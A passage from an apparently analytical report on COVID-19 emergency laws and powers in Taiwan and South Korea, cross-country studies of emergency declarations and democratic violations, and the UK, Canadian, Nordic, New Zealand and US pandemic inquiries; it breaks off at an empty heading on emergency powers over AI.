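The command center was therefore operating ten days before WHO declared a PHEIC. Taiwan is not a member of WHO and had received little help from it during SARS, so its officials were used to making their own assessments.

### A law that allowed almost anything

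On 25 February the legislature passed a special act for COVID-19, which took effect retroactively from 15 January. The act funded relief, but Article 7 let the commander take any "necessary response actions or measures" to control the disease. Anyone who disobeyed could be fined up to NT$1 million (about $33,000), more than Taiwan's annual GDP per person.

Kuo (2020), in *A Liberal Darling or an Inadvertent Hand to Dictators?*, calls Article 7 a blank cheque. The older disease law also has a catch-all clause, but it follows a list of specific measures, so judges have some idea of its limits. Article 7 has no such list, and its scope depends on what the commander thinks the situation requires.

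The commander used Article 7 to ban school pupils and teachers from travelling abroad and to lift legal limits on the use of mobile phone data. Lo Ping-cheng, a government minister, defended the travel ban as constitutional. He said that Article 7 was modelled on a disaster law that already let the heads of command centers take any necessary measures, the Taipei Times (2020) reported. This precedent did not make the wording any clearer. Article 8 went further in one respect by allowing the commander to film or photograph people who broke quarantine and to publish their personal data, according to Lee and Li's *New Law Authorizes CECC to Publicize Personal Data*.

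Parliamentary oversight was light. The cabinet had to give the legislature a written report after three months, and the premier had to give an oral one after six, the Taipei Times (2020) reported. The legislature amended the act on 21 April, before the first report was due. By August 2021 a foundation linked to the main opposition party was complaining that the commander's extraordinary powers had become normal and that legislators had almost no control over a relief fund of NT$840 billion, according to the Taipei Times (2021).

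Taiwan's courts did little to define the limits of Article 7. In 2022 the Constitutional Court ruled on the national health insurance database, which officials had used against COVID-19, but the emergency act was not at issue. The court found the database law partly unconstitutional because it did not say how officials could store, process and share people's records. The government had three years to fix the rules and had to let people refuse third-party use of their data (Taipei Times, 2022). In 2025 the court declined to hear the case of a man who could not vote in the November 2022 local elections because he was in quarantine (Taipei Times, 2025). The legal scholar Lin raises the concern that three years of mass quarantine had weaker legal safeguards than the SARS quarantine the court had upheld.

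Taiwan's emergency powers ended in 2023. The command center closed on 1 May, after nearly 1,200 days, according to Central News Agency's *Taiwan to downgrade classification of COVID-19, disband CECC* (2023). The special act, which the legislature had extended in May 2022, lapsed at the end of June.

Article 7 cannot explain Taiwan's early success, because Taiwan had already opened the command center, closed its border to Chinese visitors and rationed masks before the article passed. If any law helped in those weeks, it was the one written after SARS, mainly the part that specified who was in charge.

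### South Korea after MERS

In May 2015 a traveller brought MERS to South Korea from the Middle East. The virus spread mostly through hospitals, infected 186 people and killed 38. The government at first refused to name the hospitals, so people kept visiting them without knowing the risk, and a public outcry followed.

The National Assembly responded that summer by amending the Infectious Disease Control and Prevention Act. Health authorities could now obtain the location data of patients and suspected contacts from phone companies, through the police and without a court warrant. They could also get medical, immigration and card-payment records. Officials had to inform the people whose data they collected and delete the data when they had finished with it. Another amendment required the government to publish patients' movements and the places they had visited. In 2016 South Korea also introduced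 emergency approval for diagnostic tests, which lets manufacturers sell a test in an outbreak before it passes full review.

South Korea confirmed its first COVID-19 case on 20 January 2020. A week later, officials met test manufacturers at Seoul's main railway station and promised them fast approval. They approved the first commercial kit on 4 February, two weeks before a large outbreak began in the city of Daegu. Laboratories could then test many thousands of people a day, and investigators used phone and payment data to find the contacts of people who tested positive.

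Local governments soon published such detailed itineraries that neighbours and internet users could identify patients and speculate about their private lives. The National Human Rights Commission objected in a public recommendation on 9 March, and within a week the national authorities told local governments to publish less. In May, after an outbreak in Seoul's nightclubs, officials obtained the phone records of about 10,000 people who had been near the clubs. One of them complained to the Constitutional Court, which in April 2024 upheld the power to collect such data. Like the British and Spanish rulings, but unlike the commission's recommendation, this ruling came too late to affect what officials did.

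### Law, memory and luck

Kuo warns against attributing Taiwan's success to its law and gives Britain as a counterexample. A comparative study had praised the British legal response as a model, while Britain's death toll was among the worst. Like Taiwan, Britain had rewritten its epidemic law after SARS, but it had seen only a handful of SARS cases and no deaths. Its ministers had no memory of a frightening outbreak and were slow to use the powers the law gave them.

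Both the United States and South Korea had the legal power they needed to approve tests quickly. Congress had created emergency approval in 2004, twelve years before South Korea did. American regulators authorized CDC's own test on 4 February 2020, the same day that South Korea approved its first commercial kit. But many American laboratories could not get the CDC test to work, and regulators did not relax the rules for other laboratories until 29 February. South Korean officials had brought in several manufacturers early, so one faulty product could not hold up testing across the country.

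Other advantages are harder to separate from the law. Taiwan is an island, and South Korea's only land border is closed, so both could watch arrivals closely. Taiwan had national health records that officials could link to travel histories, and it raised mask production from about 2.4 million a day in January to 13 million in early March. Its government also distrusted information from China, which in this case gave it good reason to act before the evidence was complete. Trust in government may have helped Taiwan, but it is a less convincing explanation for South Korea, where pre-pandemic surveys found fairly little of it.

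Comparison is difficult mainly because the outbreak that led each country to change its law also left people with memories of it. After SARS, Taiwan had a command center, but it also had voters and officials who had seen what happened without one. Two countries are too few to show whether the law or the memory mattered more. The timing suggests that officials acted so early because they remembered the earlier outbreak, and that the law let them do so without first arguing about authority. Taiwan's later record is another reason for caution about crediting the law. Taiwan had the same laws in 2022, when Omicron spread among older people who were not fully vaccinated, and most of its COVID-19 deaths occurred that year.

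### Which states declared an emergency

Studies of many countries can reduce the role of luck. Lundgren and colleagues counted emergencies in 180 states up to June 2020 and used regression to estimate what made a declaration more likely. They allowed for income, age structure, the strictness of existing measures and COVID-19 deaths. A state was more likely to declare an emergency if many others in its region had done so. Weak democracies were more likely to declare one than strong democracies or dictatorships, perhaps, in the case of dictatorships, because dictators already have the powers they want.

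The number of deaths made no measurable difference to whether countries declared an emergency, and 50 did so before anyone there had died of COVID-19. This could mean that governments prepared early, as the researchers suggest, or that they copied their neighbours without much thought. *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, from the Stockholm School of Economics, describes similar copying of the restrictions themselves, which may have led some countries to lock down too early or too late.

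Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *This time is different?*, asked instead what governments stood to gain from declaring an emergency. They scored constitutions on how easily a government can declare one and on what it can then do, such as suspend rights, censor the media or dissolve parliament. Their main analysis covers 158 countries up to 10 May 2020. The ease of declaring an emergency did not matter, but governments that would gain more power were much more likely to declare one. They conclude that governments behaved like "power-maximizers" and that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant.

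Their own results do not support the second half of that conclusion. Governments with more recorded infections were significantly more likely to declare an emergency, even after the researchers controlled for the emergency powers available. Lundgren and colleagues, however, say that using infections instead of deaths did not change their result. The two teams used different periods and controls, so it is unclear how much severity mattered. International IDEA's *Pandemic states of emergency* gives some support to the sceptics, since the number of countries declaring emergencies peaked in the first wave and never returned to that level in the much larger later waves.

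Bjørnskov and Voigt also found that some governments used decrees instead of declaring an emergency. Among democracies whose leaders had weak powers of decree in normal times, 79 percent declared an emergency, whether doing so added many powers or few. Among those with strong powers of decree, 41 percent declared one where it added few powers and 60 percent where it added many. The unchanged rate in the first group fits poorly with the theory that governments declared emergencies to gain power. Some may have had no other quick way to act. A country that declares no emergency is therefore not necessarily more restrained. Neither Taiwan nor South Korea used its constitution's emergency powers, because ordinary statutes already gave officials most of the powers they needed.

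### Were the emergencies lawful?

In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali examined 853 emergency declarations from before the pandemic and classed 115 as unlawful. They found that autocratic governments broke their constitutions more often than democratic ones, and that unlawful emergencies were more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters.

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that the pattern reversed in the pandemic, when unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies. More surprisingly, countries with better records on the rule of law were also at higher risk. One possible reason is that democracies with strict constitutions have more rules to break, and a government in a hurry may break one without intending to seize power, as New Zealand's did with its lockdown. Permissive emergency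 clauses also raised the risk, so broad drafting does not seem to keep governments within the law.

### Did breaking democratic standards save lives?

The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which measures democracy around the world, ran the largest study of abuses. Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues (2021), in *Pandemic backsliding*, describe how researchers coded the conduct of 144 governments from March to December 2020. They looked for seven kinds of violation:

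- discrimination
- breaches of rights that no emergency can suspend
- violent enforcement
- measures without a time limit
- excessive limits on the legislature
- official disinformation
- restrictions on the media

They combined these into an index from 0 to 1. Lockdowns and school closures counted as violations only if they were discriminatory, disproportionate, indefinite or violently enforced.

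Only 14 countries had no violations in 2020. Media restrictions were the most common violation, with major ones in 90 countries. Emergency measures had no time limit in 51 countries, and in 29, including Hungary, the government had seriously weakened the legislature's ability to hold it to account. *Pandemic Backsliding* (Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2021) reports that the average score improved from 0.24 in the spring of 2020 to 0.18 a year later, and that the number of major violators fell from 37 to 19.

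Edgell and colleagues then compared the index with reported deaths in 138 countries, allowing for the previous quarter's deaths, age, health spending and the level of democracy. They found no significant relationship, so these data don't support leaders' claims that they had to break democratic standards to save lives. But the null result doesn't prove that violations had no effect. More violations were associated with more deaths in the third quarter of 2020 and fewer in the fourth, and these opposite associations roughly cancelled out.

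Some kinds of violation did correlate with deaths. Countries with violent enforcement had more deaths, perhaps because brutality turned people against the rules, or because police became violent where people were already disobeying. Countries that restricted the media reported fewer deaths. Edgell and colleagues suspect that those governments were hiding deaths, which is plausible, but the same relationship appeared when they used excess deaths, the number above what would be normal for the time of year, which should include hidden COVID-19 deaths. That check covered only 63 countries, none in sub-Saharan Africa, so the relationship remains unexplained.

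The index also measures something narrower than legality. Kolvani and colleagues name Denmark and New Zealand as countries with few or no violations, although both governments issued major orders in 2020 that had no legal force.

### Courts and legislatures as checks

The most encouraging result comes from Ginsburg and Versteeg, whose survey found at least one check on the executive in 82 percent of 106 countries. In a shorter account, *COVID-19 and the Bound Executive*, they add that courts also supervised decisions to postpone elections. They argue that when nobody knows the best response, several institutions together are more likely than one leader to choose measures that are limited in time and do not discriminate.

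Bjørnskov and Voigt read the same evidence less hopefully. Dozens of lawsuits against a government may show that the courts are working, but they may also show that the government keeps exceeding its powers. Both can be true, and we can't distinguish them by counting checks. What happens after a ruling also matters. Kolvani and colleagues describe how a court in Malawi blocked a national lockdown because the president had bypassed the legislature. They also describe how Lesotho's parliament met again after the High Court ruled its dissolution illegal. In El Salvador, the president defied several rulings against arbitrary detention, and his allies removed the judges in May 2021.

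The pattern seems to have been similar in international law. Lundgren and colleagues found that only a small minority of states had told the UN which rights they were suspending. According to *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, formal derogation helped to temper abuse in stable democracies but was a less reliable protection where democracy was already eroding.

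### Did preparedness scores predict anything?

The Global Health Security Index, first published in October 2019, scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics, and on their health systems, compliance with international norms, and political and environmental risks. The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second, but within a year both had among the highest COVID-19 death rates in the rich world.

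That embarrassment led many people to dismiss the index, and early studies seemed to support their view. Lundgren and colleagues used it to test whether well-prepared states were less likely to declare an emergency. The relationship was in the expected direction but not statistically significant, though their conclusion still presents preparedness as a factor. In a 2022 *Lancet* study of 177 countries up to September 2021, Thomas Bollyky and colleagues found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Trust was more strongly linked to infection rates. If that link was causal, they estimated, raising people's trust in each other everywhere to at least Denmark's level might have prevented about 40 percent of infections.

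Deaths are a difficult measure of whether preparedness helped. A country with good laboratories and registries finds more of its COVID-19 deaths, so being well prepared can make its record look worse. WHO estimated in 2022 that the pandemic had caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, almost three times the 5.4 million reported. Rich countries also tend to have more old people, who were far more likely to die.

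Jorge Ledesma and colleagues tried to correct for both problems in *BMJ Global Health* in 2023. They compared each country's estimated excess deaths with what its age structure would predict. On this measure, countries with higher scores on the index did have lower mortality. Some of the researchers had helped to create the index, so they had an interest in the result, but their corrections were reasonable and necessary. The finding is consistent with the American failure, since an average relationship allows large exceptions. Most of the capacity that the index measures is not legal.

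### How far the numbers can go

These studies measure declarations of emergency, constitutional clauses, abuses and general preparedness. None directly tests whether having a law ready saves lives. A direct test would require knowing, for each country, when officials first had the power to trace contacts or close premises and when they first used it.

Even then, the countries that prepared their laws would differ from the rest in other ways that could by themselves lower deaths. They tend to be richer, to have competent officials, or to have had a recent outbreak. Large samples do not remove this problem. If governments copied their neighbours, as Lundgren and colleagues found, the decisions of 180 states were not independent, and the sample contains less information than its size suggests.

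Better death counts would help, but excess deaths are estimates. Many poorer countries do not register all deaths even in normal years, so modellers infer much of the toll from other countries' data. The figures are therefore least reliable for countries with the weakest health systems, which makes it especially hard to tell whether a good emergency law can make up for a shortage of doctors, laboratories and money.

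## The COVID-19 inquiries

Several governments set up public inquiries to find out what ministers knew when they decided to wait, which comparisons of national death tolls rarely show. The inquiries used internal papers, private messages and testimony from the people involved, and they looked at decisions that no court had been able to judge.

### Powers that a court does not have

A court answers the legal question a claimant brings. In *Dolan*, the judges decided whether the British health secretary had the power to impose a lockdown, not whether he should have used it a week earlier. A lawsuit against him for waiting would probably have failed, because the law allowed him to act but did not require him to. An inquiry can examine such a delay and recommend changes to the law or to how the government works, but it cannot annul a rule, award damages or convict anyone.

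The UK's Inquiries Act 2005 lets an inquiry's chair summon witnesses, take evidence on oath and demand documents. Anyone who refuses without a reasonable excuse, or who deliberately conceals or destroys relevant evidence, commits an offence. An inquiry may not rule on civil or criminal liability, but it may state facts from which readers could infer it. A minister sets the terms of reference and can end the inquiry early.

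Baroness Hallett, the retired appeal judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, used these powers in April 2023 to demand Boris Johnson's WhatsApp messages and notebooks. The Cabinet Office took the Inquiry to court because it wanted to remove passages it considered irrelevant. The High Court ruled in July that the chair decides what may be relevant. A ruling for the Cabinet Office could have let the departments under investigation choose much of the evidence about themselves.

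### The UK Inquiry's modules and cost

The government set up the Inquiry on 28 June 2022, more than two years after the first lockdown. Hallett divided the work into ten modules, each with its own hearings and report. She normally expects a response to each report within six months. Six reports had appeared by the end of October 2026.

| Module | Report | UK government response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preparedness | 18 July 2024 | 16 January 2025 |
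| 2. Core decision-making | 20 November 2025 | 25 March 2026 |
| 3. Healthcare | 19 March 2026 | 14 September 2026 |
| 4. Vaccines and treatments | 16 April 2026 | 16 October 2026 |
| 5. Procurement | 14 July 2026 | Due January 2027 |
| 6. Care sector | 20 October 2026 | Due April 2027 |

The other four modules cover testing and contact tracing, children, the economy, and the effects on society. Healthcare Management's *UK did 'too little, too late', says Covid Inquiry* gives summer 2027 as the latest date for the final report.

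Some of the findings favour the government. Starmer (2026), then prime minister, noted in response that the Module 4 report recognized the unprecedented speed of the vaccination programme. MLex's *UK Covid inquiry presses need for accountability, transparency in procurement* (2026) reports that Hallett found no evidence of corruption by ministers or officials, but did find unfairness in the "high-priority" lanes for buying equipment.

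Cost is a less serious objection to the Inquiry than delay. Thomas-Symonds (2026) told Parliament in a written answer, *Covid-19 Inquiry*, that the Inquiry had cost £204 million up to the end of 2025. Government departments had spent another £111 million responding to it by September 2025. These are large sums for an inquiry, but together they come to less than a thousandth of the roughly £376 billion that the National Audit Office estimated the government would spend on its pandemic measures.

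### Late decisions

Module 2 of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry covers the decisions of the UK, Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments. It drew on oral evidence from 166 witnesses, according to the Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*. Its central finding is that all four governments repeatedly did "too little, too late".

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* describes how the first lockdown became unavoidable. Testing was too limited to show how far the virus had spread, and the health department gave misleading assurances that the country was well prepared. By 13 March 2020 it was clear there were several times more cases than officials had thought. The government announced voluntary restrictions on 16 March and a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. Hallett concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier. She rejected the view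 that imposing one was wrong, but thought earlier restrictions might have made it shorter or even unnecessary.

Critics often accuse inquiries of hindsight. The criticism is stronger against the suggestion that Britain could have avoided a lockdown entirely, which nobody can test, than against the finding that the lockdown came a week late. By 13 March, the government already had the information it needed to lock down on 16 March.

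The complaint is even weaker for the autumn. On 21 September 2020 the government's scientific advisers listed a short "circuit breaker" lockdown among the measures to consider at once, but England's second lockdown did not begin until 5 November. Advisers told the Welsh government on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, and its two-week "firebreak" began 18 days later. Scotland imposed strict local measures sooner and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. The governments had all seen exponential growth in the first wave, so they could not claim it was new to them.

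All four governments did eventually learn from their own lockdowns. When the Delta variant arrived in the spring of 2021, more than a year before the Inquiry existed, they delayed lifting restrictions so that more people could be vaccinated first.

### Advisers and the structure of government

The main source of scientific advice was the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a panel that the government assembles for each crisis. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, explains that it was designed for short emergencies. During the pandemic it met 105 times in about two years, with contributions from more than 350 scientists. She thought the advice was good, but that ministers had not clearly stated their aims, which made it harder for the scientists to advise them.

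In normal emergencies, SAGE reports to COBR, the government's crisis committee. In March 2020 ministers replaced this arrangement with several new groups, and for about two months it was unclear how scientific advice was reaching them. In May the government settled on one committee for strategy, another for operations, and a taskforce to support them. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, told the Inquiry that ministers began to ask better questions after this change. An emergency law can name who holds a power, as Taiwan's did, but officials also need to know which committee will decide how to use it.

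The UK Cabinet was often left out of decisions, and Hallett described a "toxic and chaotic culture" at the centre of the government. Small groups of ministers made the main decisions in Scotland too. The Welsh Cabinet took part fully and mostly decided by consensus, yet it also acted late in October. Wider discussion may improve a decision and make it more legitimate, but the Welsh case suggests that it does not necessarily lead to faster decisions.

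### Unclear law and overconfident messages

Hallett found that confusion between law and advice had reduced trust and compliance, and sometimes made the rules practically impossible for the police to enforce. Differences between the four nations made this worse. A government study described in her report found that people struggled to remember the rules and might not know which tier of restrictions applied to them.

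Hallett preferred the Japanese approach, which asked people to avoid closed spaces, crowded places and close contact without defining "crowded". This works well for advice but is harder to apply to criminal law, because a person facing a fine needs to know precisely what the rule forbids, as the New Zealand judges held in *Borrowdale*. Hallett recognized part of the difficulty when she said that a simpler message would need simpler regulations that changed less often.

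Johnson's optimism also damaged the message. On 19 March 2020 he said that the country could "turn the tide" within 12 weeks, but the last legal restrictions in England ended 101 weeks later. On 16 December 2020 he assured people that three households could meet at Christmas, and three days later he announced new restrictions for much of the south-east.

### The 23,000 deaths

The Module 2 report's executive summary said that modelling had "established" that a lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48 percent, or about 23,000. Much of the press coverage focused on this figure.

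The estimate came from a model that Edward Knock and colleagues at Imperial College London published in *Science Translational Medicine* in 2021, and from the evidence of their co-author Neil Ferguson. The researchers fitted the model to data on deaths, hospital patients and infections, then simulated the same epidemic with earlier measures. They estimated that deaths would have fallen from 48,600 to 25,600 (95 percent range 15,900 to 38,400). Even if the model's assumptions were right, the number of deaths avoided could therefore have been from about 10,000 to 33,000.

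The statistics regulator criticized the Inquiry on two points. In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, a letter to the Inquiry, Humpherson (2026) objected that the word "established" overstated the certainty of the result. He had also confirmed with Ferguson that the simulation moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, so people in the model began to reduce their contacts around 9 March. An earlier lockdown alone would presumably have saved fewer lives.

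In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah replied for the Inquiry that the word was "too definitive" and promised stricter checks on statistics in later summaries. He pointed out that the published paper had not made its assumption about voluntary measures clear, and that Hallett had based her finding about the missing week on all the evidence.

Other critics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, went further, arguing that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled fact (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). In 2021, the statistician Simon Wood had already challenged the usual account of the first wave, inferring from daily deaths that fatal infections had probably started to fall before the lockdown began. If he is right, voluntary changes in behaviour did more to reduce infections, and the legal order less, than the lockdown's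 supporters assume.

Humpherson's criticisms are right, but the main finding still holds. When infections are growing exponentially, almost any effective measure saves more lives if it starts a week earlier. Nobody can say with much confidence how many of those lives would be lost if the measure were voluntary.

### What the British government accepted

Hallett said the most important proposal in the first report was an independent statutory body to oversee preparedness for emergencies that affect the whole country. Ministers agreed with the report "broadly" but did not create the body (Markson, 2025, *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*).

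The response to Module 2 was similar. Two of the module's 19 recommendations were for Northern Ireland alone. The UK Government accepted most of the others at least in part, and had already carried out some of them. For example, it now invites the chief scientific advisers of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland to SAGE from the start of an emergency. It refused to make children's rights assessments a legal duty, and doubted that a single website for all restrictions would suit every emergency.

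Hallett wanted Parliament normally to approve wide-ranging health regulations before they took effect. If ministers had to act first, the regulations would typically expire within two months, and ministers would report on their use of emergency powers every two months. The government agreed that such safeguards "can be useful" but said that the right procedure depended on the emergency and was a matter for the government of the day. This leaves the choice, as in 2020, with the ministers whom the safeguards are supposed to restrain.

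It is hard to say how many recommendations the government has carried out. The first version of its public dashboard, launched in November 2025, sorted them into only two groups. The UK Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry Implementation Dashboard* (2025) defined "closed" as fully implemented and "open" as work under way, with no category for recommendations the government had rejected. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) announced a redesigned version on 27 November 2026.

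Bereaved families publish their own ratings. In September 2026, Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK's *Why we’ve launched the Covid Inquiry Recommendations Tracker* judged the first 36 recommendations as follows:

- 11 were on track.
- 13 had made moderate progress.
- Six had made little progress.
- Six had been rejected.

By this count, the government accepted about five in six recommendations, at least in some form, but even those rated "on track" are not necessarily finished. The families campaigned for the Inquiry and are not neutral, though their ratings are less severe than one might expect.

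### Canada's automatic inquiry

British ministers chose when to set up an inquiry and what it should cover. Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988 leaves the government less choice. The government must order an inquiry within 60 days of the end of any emergency declared under the Act, and the inquiry must examine why the government declared the emergency and how it used its powers. The report must reach Parliament within 360 days of the emergency's end.

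Canada's Emergencies Act replaced the War Measures Act, under which the government had interned Japanese Canadians and, in 1970, detained hundreds of people in Quebec without charge. The newer Act defines a national emergency narrowly, as an urgent, temporary and critical situation that exceeds the provinces' ability to cope or threatens the country's sovereignty or security. The situation must also be one that no other Canadian law can deal with effectively. A public order emergency further requires threats to Canada's security, as defined in the law governing its intelligence service. The relevant part of that definition requires serious violence, or the threat of it, for a political, religious or ideological purpose.

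Justin Trudeau's government was the first to use the Act, on 14 February 2022. Lenczner Slaght's *Freedom Convoy* (2026) describes how truckers and their supporters had occupied central Ottawa to protest vaccination rules and other health measures, while others blocked border crossings in Alberta and Ontario. The government banned certain protests nationwide and required banks to freeze accounts without a court order. It ended the emergency nine days later.

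Paul Rouleau, an Ontario appeal judge, led the mandatory inquiry. It held six weeks of public hearings that autumn, at which Trudeau testified, and published its report on 17 February 2023, just within the deadline. Rouleau concluded "with reluctance" that the government had met the Act's very high threshold. He called the situation a failure of policing and federalism, and accepted that reasonable, informed people could disagree with his conclusion.

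The courts disagreed. In January 2024 the Federal Court held that the declaration was unreasonable and beyond the government's powers. The Federal Court of Appeal unanimously upheld that ruling in January 2026. National Magazine's *Federal Court of Appeal says use of Emergencies Act was overreach* reports that the appeal court also found breaches of free expression and of the protection against unreasonable searches. The government asked the Supreme Court of Canada for permission to appeal on 17 March, according to *Liberal government appeals Emergencies Act decisions to the Supreme Court* (Nardi, 2026).

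Rouleau and the judges mainly disagreed about how much ministers could infer from the evidence. The intelligence service had not found a threat that met the legal definition, but Rouleau thought ministers could take a wider view, partly because of the risk that the protests would turn violent. The Federal Court said that economic damage is not serious violence. It also noted that the police had used ordinary law to deal with the clearest threat, a cache of weapons found near the Alberta blockade.

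The courts have the stronger case on the legal question. The Act is for situations that no other law can handle, and the police had cleared the most important blockade, at the bridge between Windsor and Detroit, the day before the declaration. Ottawa was a harder problem, but one city's policing problems do not easily amount to a national emergency.

The inquiry was still worthwhile. It made the government's reasoning public within a year, while the appeal ruling took almost four. It also recommended that Parliament separate the Act's definition of a threat from the one in the intelligence law, a change that would settle the main point of disagreement. But it could not give anyone a remedy for an unlawful measure, and ministers could cite its favourable conclusion for a year before a court contradicted it.

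The inquiry duty applies only when a government uses this Act. Canada fought COVID-19 itself with other laws, mostly provincial ones, so the pandemic did not trigger the duty. The strict British safeguards of 2004 had the same weakness. A duty to investigate would be harder to avoid if it applied to any restriction above a certain severity, whichever statute the government used.

### Norway and Sweden

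A commission appointed by Norway's government in April 2020 published its first report in April 2021. It judged that the country had responded well overall but had been poorly prepared. The Directorate of Health had ordered the lockdown on 12 March 2020 under the law on infectious disease, but the commission held that the constitution required the full government, meeting formally with the king, to make such an important decision.

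The Norwegian order closed schools and much of public life, but it came from a health agency, whose civil servants voters cannot remove. An agency can move faster than a cabinet, and its experts may make a better decision, but the Norwegian ministers supported the measures and could have met to adopt them that day. New Zealand had the reverse problem, because its prime minister announced measures that only the Director-General had the power to order.

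Sweden's constitution has special rules for war but gives the government no emergency powers in a peacetime crisis. The government also had little power under the country's disease law to close businesses or limit private gatherings until parliament passed a temporary pandemic act in January 2021. In its final report of February 2022, Sweden's commission supported the decision to rely mainly on advice but thought the government should have taken stronger measures in the first weeks. It also criticized ministers for leaving too much to the Public Health Agency.

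The missing powers explain only part of this. Sweden did ban large public gatherings in March 2020, and its parliament could have passed other laws quickly, as it did that spring and the following winter. In 2023 a parliamentary committee proposed constitutional rules that would let the government make more law by decree in a serious peacetime crisis. Such a change could help in a crisis that moves faster than parliament, but Hungary's example shows that the limits on this power would matter a great deal.

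### New Zealand's two phases

New Zealand's Royal Commission reported twice. The first phase produced [39 recommendations] in November 2024, according to the Science Media Centre's *Learning from NZ’s response to Covid-19*. By then a new coalition had replaced the government that ran the pandemic response and had ordered a second phase with different commissioners and broader terms. The second phase examined key decisions from February 2021 to October 2022, including those on vaccines.

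The final report appeared on 10 March 2026 with 24 more recommendations. They include limits on passing laws under urgency and a plan to present any future elimination strategy as temporary, according to the Science Media Centre's *Covid inquiry phase two*. The limits on urgency would have applied to the COVID-19 act that Parliament passed in two days in May 2020. In *Whītiki Aotearoa* (2026), the NZ Royal Commission COVID-19 Lessons Learned writes that, with hindsight, pandemic law could offer clearer powers, more flexibility and stronger safeguards for rights.

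The wider inquiry produced a sober result, though a new government may widen an inquiry simply to embarrass its predecessor. The psychologist Marc Wilson told the Science Media Centre that anyone hoping for an exposé of corruption and incompetence would be disappointed. The second phase also covered the later period, when vaccine requirements had made the response much more divisive. But it delayed the end of the process by more than a year, and on the day of the final report the Public Health Communication Centre was still urging the government to act on both sets of recommendations.

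### The United States without a commission

Members of both parties in Congress proposed a national commission modelled on the one that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, but Congress never created it. A group of 34 experts had begun preparing for such a commission, led by the historian Philip Zelikow, who had directed the earlier commission's staff. The group had no power to demand documents or testimony, and it published its own conclusions as a book in 2023.

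A Republican-led House subcommittee did have those powers. Its final report, published in December 2024, ran to more than 500 pages and concluded that the virus most likely came from a laboratory in Wuhan. It also condemned lockdowns and mask mandates. The Democratic members published a separate report that disputed much of this and accused the majority of pursuing public health officials for political reasons.

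The majority's report contains useful evidence, but readers who distrusted the majority party could easily dismiss it. Denmark's parliament had a similar problem when it judged Frederiksen, though both sides there started with the same facts from the independent Mink Commission. An American commission might also have split along party lines, but the commission on the September 11 attacks, with five members from each party, issued a unanimous report.

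### Do governments learn from inquiries?

The case for inquiries depends on governments changing what they do, and Britain's record before 2020 is discouraging. In 2017 the Institute for Government, a research organization, counted 68 public inquiries since 1990 and found that parliamentary committees had fully followed up only six. Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK say that around 30 inquiries into healthcare scandals over three decades made more than 1,400 recommendations, and that governments fully implemented one in five. The one-in-five figure may understate the inquiries' effect, since a government can reject a specific recommendation and still fix the problem.

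The care homes show the harm that can follow when a government leaves a recommendation unfinished. A 2016 pandemic exercise had identified social care as a particular concern, but the government had not finished the resulting work when COVID-19 arrived. In March 2020, hospitals discharged patients into care homes without a requirement to test them, largely because there were too few tests. The System on Trial (2026), in *No Protective Ring Around the Care Homes*, recounts Hallett's later findings that more than 43,000 care home deaths involved the virus and that the government's claim to have protected the homes from the start was unfounded. Better plans would not have prevented all those deaths, because the virus also reached homes through staff.

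Delay makes it easier for recommendations to lapse. Module 2 reported five years and eight months after the lockdown, when the prime minister and health secretary of 2020 had long since left office. Two committees of MPs had already concluded in October 2021 that the slow early response was among the worst public health failures in British history. Hallett's Inquiry added sworn evidence, private messages and a comparison of four governments, which makes the conclusion much harder to dispute. But ministers could have acted on the MPs' report four years earlier.

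A spokesperson defended the Inquiry as "unlike any previous public inquiry" (Newswav, *Government has spent more than 100m so far responding to Covid inquiry*). Its scope is exceptional. Norway and Sweden managed a broad subject differently, by publishing early findings while the crisis continued. Sweden's commission reported on the care of older people in December 2020, during the second wave.

Inquiries may also encourage officials to write less down. Jason Leitch, Scotland's national clinical director, called deleting WhatsApp messages a "pre-bed ritual" in a 2021 message, though he later described this as a flippant exaggeration. Nicola Sturgeon, the former first minister, admitted deleting hers but said that official records contained everything important. These habits began before the Inquiry, and fear of freedom of information requests may explain them better. The Scottish government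 has since banned WhatsApp from official devices, which will help only if officials move their discussions to recorded channels rather than unrecorded phone calls.

There is some evidence of reform. The UK government rewrote its crisis manual in April 2025, making separate committees for strategy and operations the default. That autumn it ran Exercise Pegasus, its largest pandemic exercise, which tested the new taskforce with officials from all four nations. It published a pandemic strategy in March 2026. The Inquiry had recommended regular exercises in its first report, so it probably deserves some credit. But governments can forget the lessons of an exercise, as the UK did after 2016, and the results of Pegasus are not due until the winter of 2026.

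The Inquiry has little power to insist on more. If a government does not respond in time, the Inquiry sends a series of letters, the third of which expresses "disappointment", according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations*. The four governments have agreed to publish progress updates every May and November, starting in November 2026. Once the Inquiry closes, nobody will have a specific duty to check them. In 2024 a House of Lords committee proposed a permanent parliamentary committee to follow up the recommendations of every public inquiry. It would cost very little compared with the inquiries and, unlike a bereaved families' group, could summon ministers to explain why they had not kept their promises.

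## Emergency action and legal powers over AI

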